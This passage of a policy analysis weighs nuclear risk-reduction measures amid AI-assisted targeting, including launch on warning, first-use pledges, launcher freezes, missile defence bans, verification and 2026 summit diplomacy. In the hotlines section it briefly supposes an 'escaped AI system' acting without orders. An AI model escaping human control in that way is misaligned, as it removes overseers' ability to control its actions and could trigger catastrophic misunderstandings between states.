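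The United States is best placed to give up launch on warning. War on the Rocks' *A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge* calls keeping silo missiles ready to launch under attack dangerous, and also pointless because submarines at sea and dispersed bombers could retaliate without them. The country has about 400 silo missiles with one warhead each. *Proceedings August 2025* (2026) puts its deployed strategic warheads at about 1,660, so launching on warning would save at most a quarter of those warheads.

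China has more to lose, because it keeps most of its missiles on land. According to a Pentagon report summarised by Erickson (2025), China can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and raise the alert in three to four minutes. China's own white paper mentions better early warning and rapid response, but the Arms Control Association notes that this does not confirm a plan to launch before impact.

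A state that is warned of a nuclear attack can safely wait before launching only if enough of its force would survive a strike, and AI-assisted targeting could make that less likely. In an invented example, planning to launch on warning adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mistaken nuclear war. While the state's submarines are safe, giving up that plan might add only 0.01 points to the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, so waiting makes war less likely overall. If a rival's AI could find the submarines, giving up the plan might add 0.2 points instead, and waiting would make war more likely.

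However, launching on warning is a poor defence against such a rival. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the alert took four minutes, Chinese leaders would have only six to decide and launch. Better tracking would also make a surprise attack seem more plausible, so leaders would be more likely to believe a false alarm. A state in this position would gain more from hiding its forces than from launching them faster.

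Storing warheads separately would also create a race in a crisis, because both sides would hurry to refit them and whichever finished first could attack the other's depots. Changing launch plans instead avoids that race, although rivals would have to trust that the change had been made. The United States could change its plans alone and still lower its own risk of a mistaken launch.

### Promises about first use

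A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless someone else uses them first. China has had one since 1964. Kimball prefers a sole-purpose declaration, in which states agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. That wording is slightly looser, because a government could argue that it allows a first strike against an enemy about to launch.

If rivals believed each other's no-first-use promises, they would have less reason to fear an AI-guided nuclear first strike. A government losing a fast conventional war would also have ruled out responding with nuclear weapons, which Ford says the largest powers have considered. But the promises don't prevent false alarms, and a state that launches because of one uses nuclear weapons first while believing it is retaliating.

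The main difficulty with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first is getting other states to believe it. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* argues that neither China nor the United States relies on using nuclear weapons first, but each fears that the other does. It says a joint no-first-use agreement would probably not be credible enough to end this fear, and recommends more openness about specific weapons, including short-range ones. A state could also make its promise more believable by giving up the weapons that are most useful in a first strike, such as silo-based missiles with several warheads.

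AI may make no-first-use pledges harder to keep. If country A used conventional missiles and drones to destroy country B's nuclear launchers, A would not have broken its pledge, but B would break its own if it used its nuclear weapons before losing them. The more AI improves such conventional attacks, the less B gains from A's pledge and the more it risks by keeping its own. American allies have a similar worry. South Korea may want Washington to keep the option of answering a devastating conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and could want its own bomb if Washington gave up that option.

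### Freezing launchers

In July 2026, Kimball proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT freeze their strategic launchers (mainly silos, missile trucks, submarine tubes and bombers) at current numbers. The table lists his launcher figures beside the warhead estimates given earlier.

| Party | Strategic launchers | Warheads available to the military | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
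| United States | Fewer than 800 | 3,700 | At least 4.6 |
| Russia | Fewer than 800 | 4,400 | At least 5.5 |
| China | About 550, including unfilled silos | 620 | 1.1 |
| France and Britain together | About 96 | 515 | 5.4 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some warheads, especially in Russia, are for shorter-range weapons. Still, it shows that counting launchers makes China look much closer to the United States than counting warheads does. China has roughly 70% as many launchers but only 17% as many warheads.

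A freeze on launchers alone would still let China greatly expand its arsenal. If about 100 of its 320 new silos hold missiles, it could fill the other 220 without adding a launcher. Its arsenal would then reach 840 warheads with one on each new missile, or 1,280 with three, which is well above the Pentagon's forecast for 2030.

The United States would have even more room to add warheads, since it has about 2,000 available beyond the 1,660 it deploys on strategic forces and could load many of them onto existing missiles and bombers. Kimball, in *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, warned that Washington and Moscow could soon add warheads this way for the first time in more than 35 years. By December 2026, writing for the Arms Control Association, he had added to his proposals a pledge not to put more warheads on existing delivery systems. The states would have to agree whether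 loading a missile into an empty silo breaks that pledge. If it doesn't, the pledge would restrain the United States and Russia much more than China.

Limiting the material for new warheads could close some of this gap. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021), a Carnegie Endowment study, proposes that neither China nor the United States make plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States stopped doing so decades ago. According to the study, American intelligence judged that China's existing stock was too small for it to match the American arsenal.

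### What unequal limits offer each side

A freeze would preserve a US lead of up to 250 launchers over China and stop China from digging more silos. But the United States would face about 1,350 Russian and Chinese launchers with fewer than 800 of its own. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said New START's limits were "no longer relevant" when one nuclear power was expanding so fast and another had many weapons outside the treaty (quoted in Schneider 2026, *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*). The same objection applies to a freeze at nearly the same level.

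The strength of that objection depends on what the missiles are for. If Washington wants to be able to destroy China's new silos, it would need 640 warheads, nearly two fifths of its deployed total. If it only wants to retaliate, the number of silos hardly matters, because building them didn't give China more cities to threaten. Supporters of damage limitation therefore have a strong reason to oppose a freeze, while people who think a secure second strike is enough have little.

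Russia would keep its equality with the United States, and the freeze would cover British and French forces, which New START left out. But the freeze would not limit the American missile defences that worry Russia. France and Britain would give up little, since their planned submarines will replace old ones.

China would keep every silo it has built, and the United States could not add launchers in response. In exchange, China would accept a lower ceiling than the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Remarks at a Joint Briefing at the UNGA First Committee* described an earlier version of the idea, in which China, France and Britain would freeze their launchers provided the United States and Russia made deeper cuts. That version offered China more, because the gap in launchers would shrink over time.

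Acton and colleagues would instead give the three largest powers the same limit by counting more kinds of weapon. Their proposed treaty would cover ground-based launchers for missiles with ranges over 475 kilometres, submarine missile tubes and longer-range bombers. China has many regional missiles, so the three totals counted this way seemed roughly equal in 2021. Equal limits would be easier for Beijing to defend at home. Acton and colleagues expected many American officials to object that the United States should build more regional missiles before agreeing to any limit.

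Opponents of a freeze also say it rewards whoever has built the most. The Hudson Institute's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* cites an estimate that a freeze in 1991 would have left the Soviet Union with as many as 13,000 long-range warheads. This is a good argument against stopping at a freeze, but Kimball proposes a freeze as a first step towards cuts.

A more serious problem is that AI would keep improving while a freeze held the number of targets fixed. Suppose B has 100 launchers and A's chance of destroying each one rises from 90% to 95%. Without a freeze, B could build another 100 and still expect ten to survive, but under a freeze it could expect only five unless it made its launchers harder to find. A freeze could slow an arms race that starts from exaggerated fear, but if the fear is justified, B would also need limits on A's interceptors and tracking.

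### Deeper cuts and elimination

China may want U.S. reductions before it accepts limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), President Trump told Fox News in November that when he asks China to stop building, its leaders ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons. Trump said a country needs only "about ten" weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

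A cut of 2,000 warheads would leave the United States with 1,700 available, nearly three times as many as China. If an attack destroyed 90% of them, 170 would survive. The United States could therefore accept the cut if China were its only concern, but it would also have to consider Russia's 4,400 warheads. *Proceedings August 2025* recommends strengthening American forces because of Chinese, Russian and North Korean goals. A matching Russian cut would address much of that concern.

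Cuts like these would reduce the damage from an all-out war, and would make an AI-assisted first strike harder if they reduced the number of attacking warheads faster than the number of targets. They would do little to reduce the danger from false alarms as long as the remaining missiles stayed on alert.

Eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the danger of a mistaken launch. It would leave the danger of the race to rearm that Schelling described, which a country with a large lead in AI might win. It would also leave conventional weapons that AI has improved, with no nuclear threat to deter their use.

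### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Governments have at least once limited a technology because it threatened their ability to retaliate. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build missile defences covering their whole countries. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each.

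Other rules kept either side from preparing a quick expansion of its defences. Neither could develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems. Each could build new early-warning radars only at the edges of its territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. The treaty also set up a commission to handle disputes. An additional statement, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*, obliged the two governments to discuss limits on any future defences that used different physical principles.

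The treaty lasted 30 years, but its effect on arsenals is hard to judge. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank critical of arms control, points out that supporters expected it to remove any Soviet reason to build more offensive missiles. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. It might have grown even faster if Soviet planners had faced a large American defence, though no one can test that. The treaty did prevent a race to build missile defences.

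President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In the White House's *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), he said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, that relations with Russia were good, and that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Terrorists have not acquired long-range missiles, but North Korea has, so part of the concern was reasonable.

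The main obstacle was the treaty's ban on defending the whole country, rather than its limit on interceptors. The American system has 44 ground-based interceptors, fewer than half the number allowed at one site, but their purpose is national defence. The Clinton administration sought an amendment to allow a small defence of this kind, but Russia refused.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seemed to do little harm at first. Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, reports that President Putin called it "mistaken" but no threat to Russia. Bush repeated a pledge to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But in 2018, according to Lamb and Grego (2026) in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems as a direct answer to the withdrawal.

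When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, both were building missile defences, so each gave something up. A limit on AI-assisted targeting would lack that balance. Pimpale argues that a country leading in AI has no incentive to join a treaty from which only its rivals would gain. Satellites could also detect interceptor sites and large radars, but they may not be able to detect an improvement in tracking software.

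### Interceptors in orbit

These difficulties make missile defence a better subject for a new agreement than software. Acton and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States ban the testing and deployment of space-based weapons that can shoot down missiles. Satellites that only detect and track missiles would remain legal. A working weapon system would need many tests, and rivals could observe at least some of them.

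A ban would weaken the last part of an AI-assisted first strike, shooting down the missiles that survive. It might also keep AI out of some very fast decisions. Many of the planned interceptors would target a missile while its engines are still burning, a period of only a few minutes for a long-range missile. Lamb and Grego warn that such a defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

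The United States would probably give up less by limiting missile defense than its leaders think. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system like Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. Defense One (2026) puts the interceptors' share of the cost at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile they could engage simultaneously. If AI cut that cost tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware, it would still be $7.3 billion per missile, far more than a rival would spend to add one.

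Even a missile defence that works poorly can provoke rivals. Lamb and Grego argue that Russia and China will respond to what they think the system might become, by adding warheads and building weapons to evade or destroy it. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* points out that both countries had already been expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years. A ban might therefore not stop their build-ups, but it would remove one of their reasons for continuing.

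American leaders would object most strongly to leaving the country open to a small attack. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) identifies two narrower aims: stopping strikes meant to kill the country's leaders and stopping attacks by states such as North Korea. A ban on orbiting weapons would still allow ground-based interceptors for both. With four fired at each missile, 100 interceptors could engage 25 missiles, which might stop a small attack but would barely affect Russia's ability to retaliate.

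A ban on testing orbital interceptors would be easiest to agree on before the tests begin. Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, reports that the first flights are due in 2027.

### Submarines and warning satellites

A limit on submarine tracking would address the AI threat most directly but would be much harder to write. Navies could promise not to follow missile submarines or put sensors in the waters where they patrol. That would protect the forces best able to retaliate after a surprise attack and make it safer to give up plans to launch on warning.

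But the same vessels, drones and software are also used to hunt the attack submarines that threaten ships. If China declared the South China Sea a refuge for its missile submarines, the United States would have to give up much of its undersea surveillance in a region where it might fight a conventional war. Secret improvements to a sonar program would also be almost impossible to detect.

Pimpale suggests limiting satellite constellations, which rivals can count, but arms control also relies on satellites. In the 1972 treaty, the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide what the treaty limited. A similar rule for mobile launchers could require B to remove camouflage that protects it from A's AI. Negotiators would have to let B show how many launchers it had without constantly revealing where they were.

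An agreement on early-warning satellites is more promising, because every state that owns them benefits if others leave them alone. Acton and colleagues propose keep-out zones, which would require China, Russia and the United States to stay a minimum distance from one another's declared high-altitude satellites. A satellite could pass through a zone if its owner gave notice and followed agreed rules. The zones would make leaders less likely to mistake a routine manoeuvre for the start of an attack, and might give them more warning of a real attack.

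The zones would not stop cyberattacks, jamming or ground-based lasers. China and Russia also seem to want the ability to threaten American satellites in a conventional war, partly because those satellites support conventional forces. But both countries have more to gain from the zones as they put more of their own warning systems in orbit.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A direct link could help leaders explain an accident, deny a faked message or say that an escaped AI system was not acting on their orders. It is inexpensive and does not limit weapons, but it works only if the other side answers and believes what it is told. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

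Launch notices prevent some misunderstandings. Russia has agreements to exchange them with the United States and China, but Acton and colleagues found in 2021 that the United States and China had no such agreement with each other. The researchers propose that all three countries announce space launches and tests of ballistic missiles, gliding missiles and missile defences, including American orbital interceptors.

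Kristensen and colleagues report that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. In December 2024, according to the Pentagon, China test-launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, which could look more like an attack than a single launch would.

In the earlier example of a warning system, only about 9% of alarms were real. If launch notices let staff explain four fifths of the false alarms, 33% of the remaining alarms would be real. Improving the sensors to produce one fifth as many false alarms would achieve the same result but cost far more. The notices must reach the people watching the screens, which Norway's did not in 1995.

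An attacker could announce a test to disguise a real launch, but announcing one missile would not explain the launch of hundreds. Governments also worry that launch notices would help foreign spies watch their tests. Acton and colleagues think the notices would help spies only a little, because intelligence agencies can already see most launches. The Quincy Institute also wants Washington and Moscow to restore notices about nuclear force movements and exercises.

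### Matching measures to threats

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help. None would do much to stop a state from attacking a rival's AI projects.

| Measure | AI-assisted first strike | Mistaken launch | Conventional war turning nuclear | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending launch on warning | Could expose land-based missiles | Helps greatly | Helps | Little effect |
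| No first use or sole purpose | Helps if rivals believe it | Little effect | Helps if rivals believe it | Could alarm allies |
| Launcher freeze with a warhead limit | Slows the arms race but fixes the number of targets | Little effect | Little effect | Helps slightly |
| Deeper cuts | Depends on which weapons go | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if allies feel safe |
| Elimination | Ends it unless states rearm | Ends it unless states rearm | Ends it unless states rearm | Helps if it lasts |
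| Ban on orbital interceptors | Helps | Helps slightly | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limits on submarine tracking | Helps greatly if states comply | Helps indirectly | Helps slightly | Little effect |
| Keep-out zones for satellites | Helps slightly | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Hotlines and launch notices | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Little effect |

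## Would nuclear-armed states agree, and could compliance be checked?

Many of these measures would work only if several governments accepted them and each could verify whether the others were complying. Verification has worked well for large weapons that satellites can see and less well for small ones in bunkers, and no arms control treaty has tried to verify software.

### Launchers, warheads and software

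Launchers are the easiest to count. A silo takes months to dig, a missile submarine takes years to build, and satellites can photograph both. Truck-mounted launchers are harder to count because they move, so the 1991 START treaty let each side ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base and display its mobile missiles while satellites passed overhead.

Several warheads can fit under one missile's nose cone, where satellites can't see them. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads after their hosts uncovered its front end. Suppose a state declares 400 missiles with one warhead each but has secretly put three on each of 40 missiles. Inspectors who check ten missiles at random have about a 65% chance of finding a violation. If the state has altered only four missiles, the chance is about 10%. A few visits can therefore deter large-scale cheating but not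 small-scale cheating.

Warheads in storage, which the treaties between Washington and Moscow did not cover, are even harder to check. Inspectors would have to enter the bunkers and confirm that a sealed container held a real weapon. Radiation detectors can help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used them to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the similar-looking SS-25, which it did not. The two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons.

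A more detailed measurement could show that a warhead is genuine, but it would also reveal secrets of its design. Engineers have therefore built "information barriers", devices that take the measurement and display only "pass" or "fail". Britain and Norway have tested prototypes. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had rigged the device.

Software in a secret command system is much harder to check than any of these. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. A government could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. A digital fingerprint would reveal whether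 a file had changed, but not whether the warning centre was running that file. Inspectors who did study the real program would also learn which signals it misreads.

### When inspection is dangerous

That last problem is an extreme case of a general one. Rivals could agree to keep the same balance of weapons for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they rarely do because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also show the other side how to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

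In their model, country B can arm in secret while country A watches. In each period, B's programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. The deal saves the two sides a total of *S*, which A can use to reward B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. Leaving out the discount for future gains, B will comply if

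[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. Then A must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme in each period. If satellites and spies can give A that chance, B can keep its bases closed. If they can't, B has to admit inspectors, who may see where its launchers shelter or how its command posts connect. B won't open its bases if that knowledge would make an attack attractive enough for A to break the deal, so sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for A and safe enough for B.

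Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme left to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

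The theory is better at explaining which agreements states can make than why they abandon them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted a national missile defence, not because inspections were dangerous. Inspection was also not the main American objection to keeping New START's limits.

AI could make the trade-off worse, because a few inspection visits might give A the close-up pictures of B's real launchers and decoys that A needs to train its recognition software. AI also looks the same in civilian and military use and is used across much of a country's armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to design for technology with both features, because inspectors have to examine more and will see more secrets.

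### Checking from a distance

One response is to verify compliance without inspectors. Igor Morić and Matt Korda, who helps compile the Federation of American Scientists' warhead estimates, have proposed "cooperative technical means", in which states make their weapons easier for each other's satellites to observe. One government might ask another to open a particular silo hatch at a set time. This extends the START practice of opening garage roofs, and it would suit governments that no longer want foreign inspectors on their bases.

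AI could search satellite images for signs of cheating, much as analysts already use it to look for secret nuclear plants. In Coe and Vaynman's model, making cheating easier to detect without requiring a state to open its bases makes more agreements possible. This kind of monitoring works best for silos, whose locations are already known. For mobile launchers, software good enough to verify a treaty might also be good enough to guide an attack. A treaty could reduce that danger by limiting verification to occasional displays of the launchers, which would then drive away.

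A satellite can see a missile in an open silo but can't count the warheads under its nose cone. Monitoring software also produces false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If a program checks 500 launchers every month and is wrong about one in 1,000, it will report about six false violations a year. Human analysts would have to review each report, and the two governments would need a private way to discuss it before anyone made it public.

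A different proposal would verify how states use AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, fitted to each advanced chip, that could give rivals reliable evidence of what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. To overcome mistrust, each device could contain two of these processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and would lock if their outputs disagreed. International staff would oversee the factories and take apart a random sample of the devices.

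Examining one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 rigged ones, but only about a 5% chance of catching a batch of 50. Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of chips, so this method could help monitor an agreement about the AI race. It is much less suitable for nuclear command, where a warning program might run on a few dozen chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably escape the system. Governments would also have to register their existing chips and guard against hidden flaws in the design. Generals are unlikely to accept a processor partly made by an adversary in a missile-warning centre.

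### Leaders and laggards

Even with perfect verification, a state that is ahead may not want a limit. Suppose its leaders value being ahead in AI-assisted targeting at 10, being behind at −10, and a treaty that keeps both sides equal at 0. If they think they have an 80% chance of staying ahead and a 20% chance of falling behind, the race is worth 6 to them and they will refuse the treaty. If they think the chance of staying ahead is only 40%, the race is worth −2 and they should accept. If racing also has drawbacks they value at −4, they should accept whenever the chance of staying ahead is below 70%.

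A leading state that expects to be overtaken therefore has a good reason to negotiate early, but few do. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes this to secrecy. States hide new technology so that rivals can't copy it. Because the rivals also hide their work, the leading state can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Canfil supports the argument with data on agreements since 1850 and with two exceptions, weather weapons and deep-seabed launch systems, which states restricted before anyone depended on them.

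If Pimpale is right that the United States leads China in AI by only about seven months, it may have more reason to accept early limits than Pimpale suggests. But American officials would have to believe both that the lead is short and that they can't lengthen it, and current policy gives little sign of either belief.

The country that is behind can also refuse. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one explanation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, the plan failed because Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On the same account, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. A ban on AI-assisted tracking might therefore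 come too early for the leader to accept, or look unfair to everyone else if it took effect after the leader had finished its system.

States may also hold out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on Schelling's observation that negotiators share an interest in reaching a deal but disagree over who should gain most from it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, so they don't share the American interest in stability. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, even a hostile state will comply if it expects to get caught cheating and lose more than it gains. This reasoning applies to silos, which satellites can count, but not to software. Cold War adversaries also agreed to treaty limits while trying to weaken each other.

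### What Beijing wants from arms control

Acton and colleagues found that China, Russia and the United States all say they support arms control but disagree about its purposes and what must come before it. American negotiators usually start with numbers and inspections, while China starts with intentions and so emphasises its no-first-use pledge. China also says the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. In February 2026, Space War reported, China said that expecting it to join three-way talks was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" because its arsenal is so much smaller.

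The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has explained why openness looks more dangerous to China than to the United States. For decades China had too few missiles to be sure that any would survive an American attack, so it relied on American uncertainty about their number and location. Publishing those details would have weakened its deterrent. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, transparency reduced China's security more than it reduced that of the United States. This loss of security should shrink as China's force grows, but better AI tracking could increase it again.

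Tong Zhao's explanation of China's build-up is political rather than based on fear, and it gives less reason to expect technical reassurance to be enough. If Xi is building weapons to make Washington accept China's rise, he will judge an agreement partly by the status it gives him. He might prefer a treaty with equal limits to one that set a lower limit for China, even if China had no plans to build up to the equal limit.

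China's formal position may have softened slightly. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published statement at a summit in November 2026 left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. But Trump says Chinese leaders asked him for a cut of 2,000 weapons, which suggests that the demand remains. *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026) argues that Beijing offers talks, and threatens to leave them, to win other concessions. This fits what happened after one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, when China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

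### A year of contacts

The three largest nuclear powers were in contact in 2026 despite the lack of negotiations. In February, soon after New START expired, American officials met separately with Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. The American officials described the talks as a step towards discussions among all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. Trump also suggested to Xi a three-way cap on warheads and reported a "positive response", according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

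Before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, Kimball urged them to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. The dialogue, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes as a safety channel, could come to cover AI in nuclear command if both governments want that.

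Officials from the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the governments has published the content or results of the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the group, had wanted to discuss reducing risks and ending the production of material for weapons. The five have met infrequently in this way since 2010, but never at the level of heads of state.

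A dispute over nuclear testing has made these contacts harder. American officials say China set off a nuclear explosion of about ten tons in June 2020, less than a thousandth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They have discussed reciprocal visits to test sites, which might settle such accusations, but Chinese officials denied a CNN report that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. On 8 October a senior American official repeated the accusation in a public presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". He also argued that the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty can't detect very small tests.

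Contacts with Russia are more limited. The United States broke off regular talks on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями* (2026).

Trump then put "denuclearization", his term for nuclear reductions, on the agenda of the first summit between the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders and clear instructions to begin expert talks would be a significant result. The leaders made the commitment but published no instructions. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads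 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It gives no date, agenda or level of officials, and doesn't mention AI.

After the summit, Trump told Reuters again that a deal would be hard but promised to keep raising the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). The next day, Ryabkov said he saw no reason to expect formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. He said the summit might bring detailed work closer, but thought it would be rash to consider nuclear weapons separately from new kinds of arms, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December.

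### Is AI the easier subject?

In November 2026 Perry World House launched a project based on the idea that concern about AI could produce nuclear agreements that traditional arms control can't. Perry World House doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. It notes that governments are investing in deterrence instead, including France, which announced plans in March to enlarge its arsenal. But all of these governments worry about AI, and that worry has already led to some modest cooperation.

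One objection is that AI changes too fast for diplomats. Perry World House replies that diplomats need only keep pace with armed forces, which take years to absorb it. It adds that AI's commercial origins help, because an agreement can refer to testing standards that companies already publish, whereas governments keep their weapons programmes secret. The point about slow adoption is reasonable for nuclear command, where officers replace equipment slowly, but less convincing for conventional targeting, where the American armed forces were already using AI in the 2026 war with Iran.

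No nuclear-armed state supported the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, but those that gave reasons objected to the wording or the forum rather than to human control itself. The vote is therefore strong evidence that these states would not accept rules made at the UN, and weaker evidence that they would reject a deal among themselves.

China's behaviour in 2024 is the best evidence for Perry World House's argument, because China and the United States found something to agree on in AI when they couldn't in arms control. In September a conference in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, but China didn't. Two months later Xi agreed to a narrower statement on human control with President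 Biden, although China had already halted its nuclear arms talks with Washington.

The promise was also easy to make, because neither country was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, and neither had to change anything or admit an inspector. A promise to keep separate warning sensors or not to hack a rival's command system would demand more of them. Another dispute over Taiwan could also end the dialogue agreed in September 2026 as abruptly as one ended the nuclear talks. AI looks like an easier route to modest promises and regular contact between officials, but there is no sign yet that it is an easier route to nuclear cuts.

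### Which measures are most plausible?

The table ranks the measures by how likely nuclear-armed states are to adopt them in the next few years. The ratings are judgements based on past agreements, current positions and how well rivals could check compliance.

| Measure | What it needs | Could rivals check it? | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | One government | They don't need to | High |
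| Independent sensor checks and limits on AI-written launch options | One government | They don't need to | High |
| Launch notices between the United States and China | A pledge | Yes, they can see launches | Fairly high |
| Human control over the decision to launch | A pledge | Hardly | Fairly high if vague, low if precise |
| Ending plans to launch on warning | One government | Only if it also changes its equipment | Moderate to low |
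| Not hacking nuclear command | A pledge | Hardly | Moderate to low |
| Launcher freeze | A pledge, then a treaty | Yes, mostly from space | Moderate to low |
| No first use or sole purpose, for states without such a policy | A pledge | Hardly | Low |
| Ban on orbital interceptors | A verified treaty | Largely, by watching tests | Low |
| Warhead limits and deep cuts | A verified treaty | Only with inspectors | Low |
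| Limits on AI tracking software | A verified treaty | No | Very low |
| Elimination | A verified treaty | With great difficulty | Very low |

Most steps that a government can take alone rank near the top because they don't depend on other states agreeing or complying. The exception is ending launch on warning, an option the United States and Russia still insist they need.

A US president can sign a pledge quickly, without the two-thirds vote of senators present that a treaty requires, but the next president can ignore it. A pledge to give notice of missile launches ranks highest because giving notice takes little effort, Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States and China, and a missing notice would be obvious. A pledge on human control ranks nearly as high, but only if it is worded so generally that it would change little about how states use AI.

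Satellites could check most of a launcher freeze, so the five states could begin with a political promise and negotiate a treaty later. This makes a freeze more practical than a warhead limit, which would require them to agree on inspections first, but it would still let them load more warheads onto their launchers.

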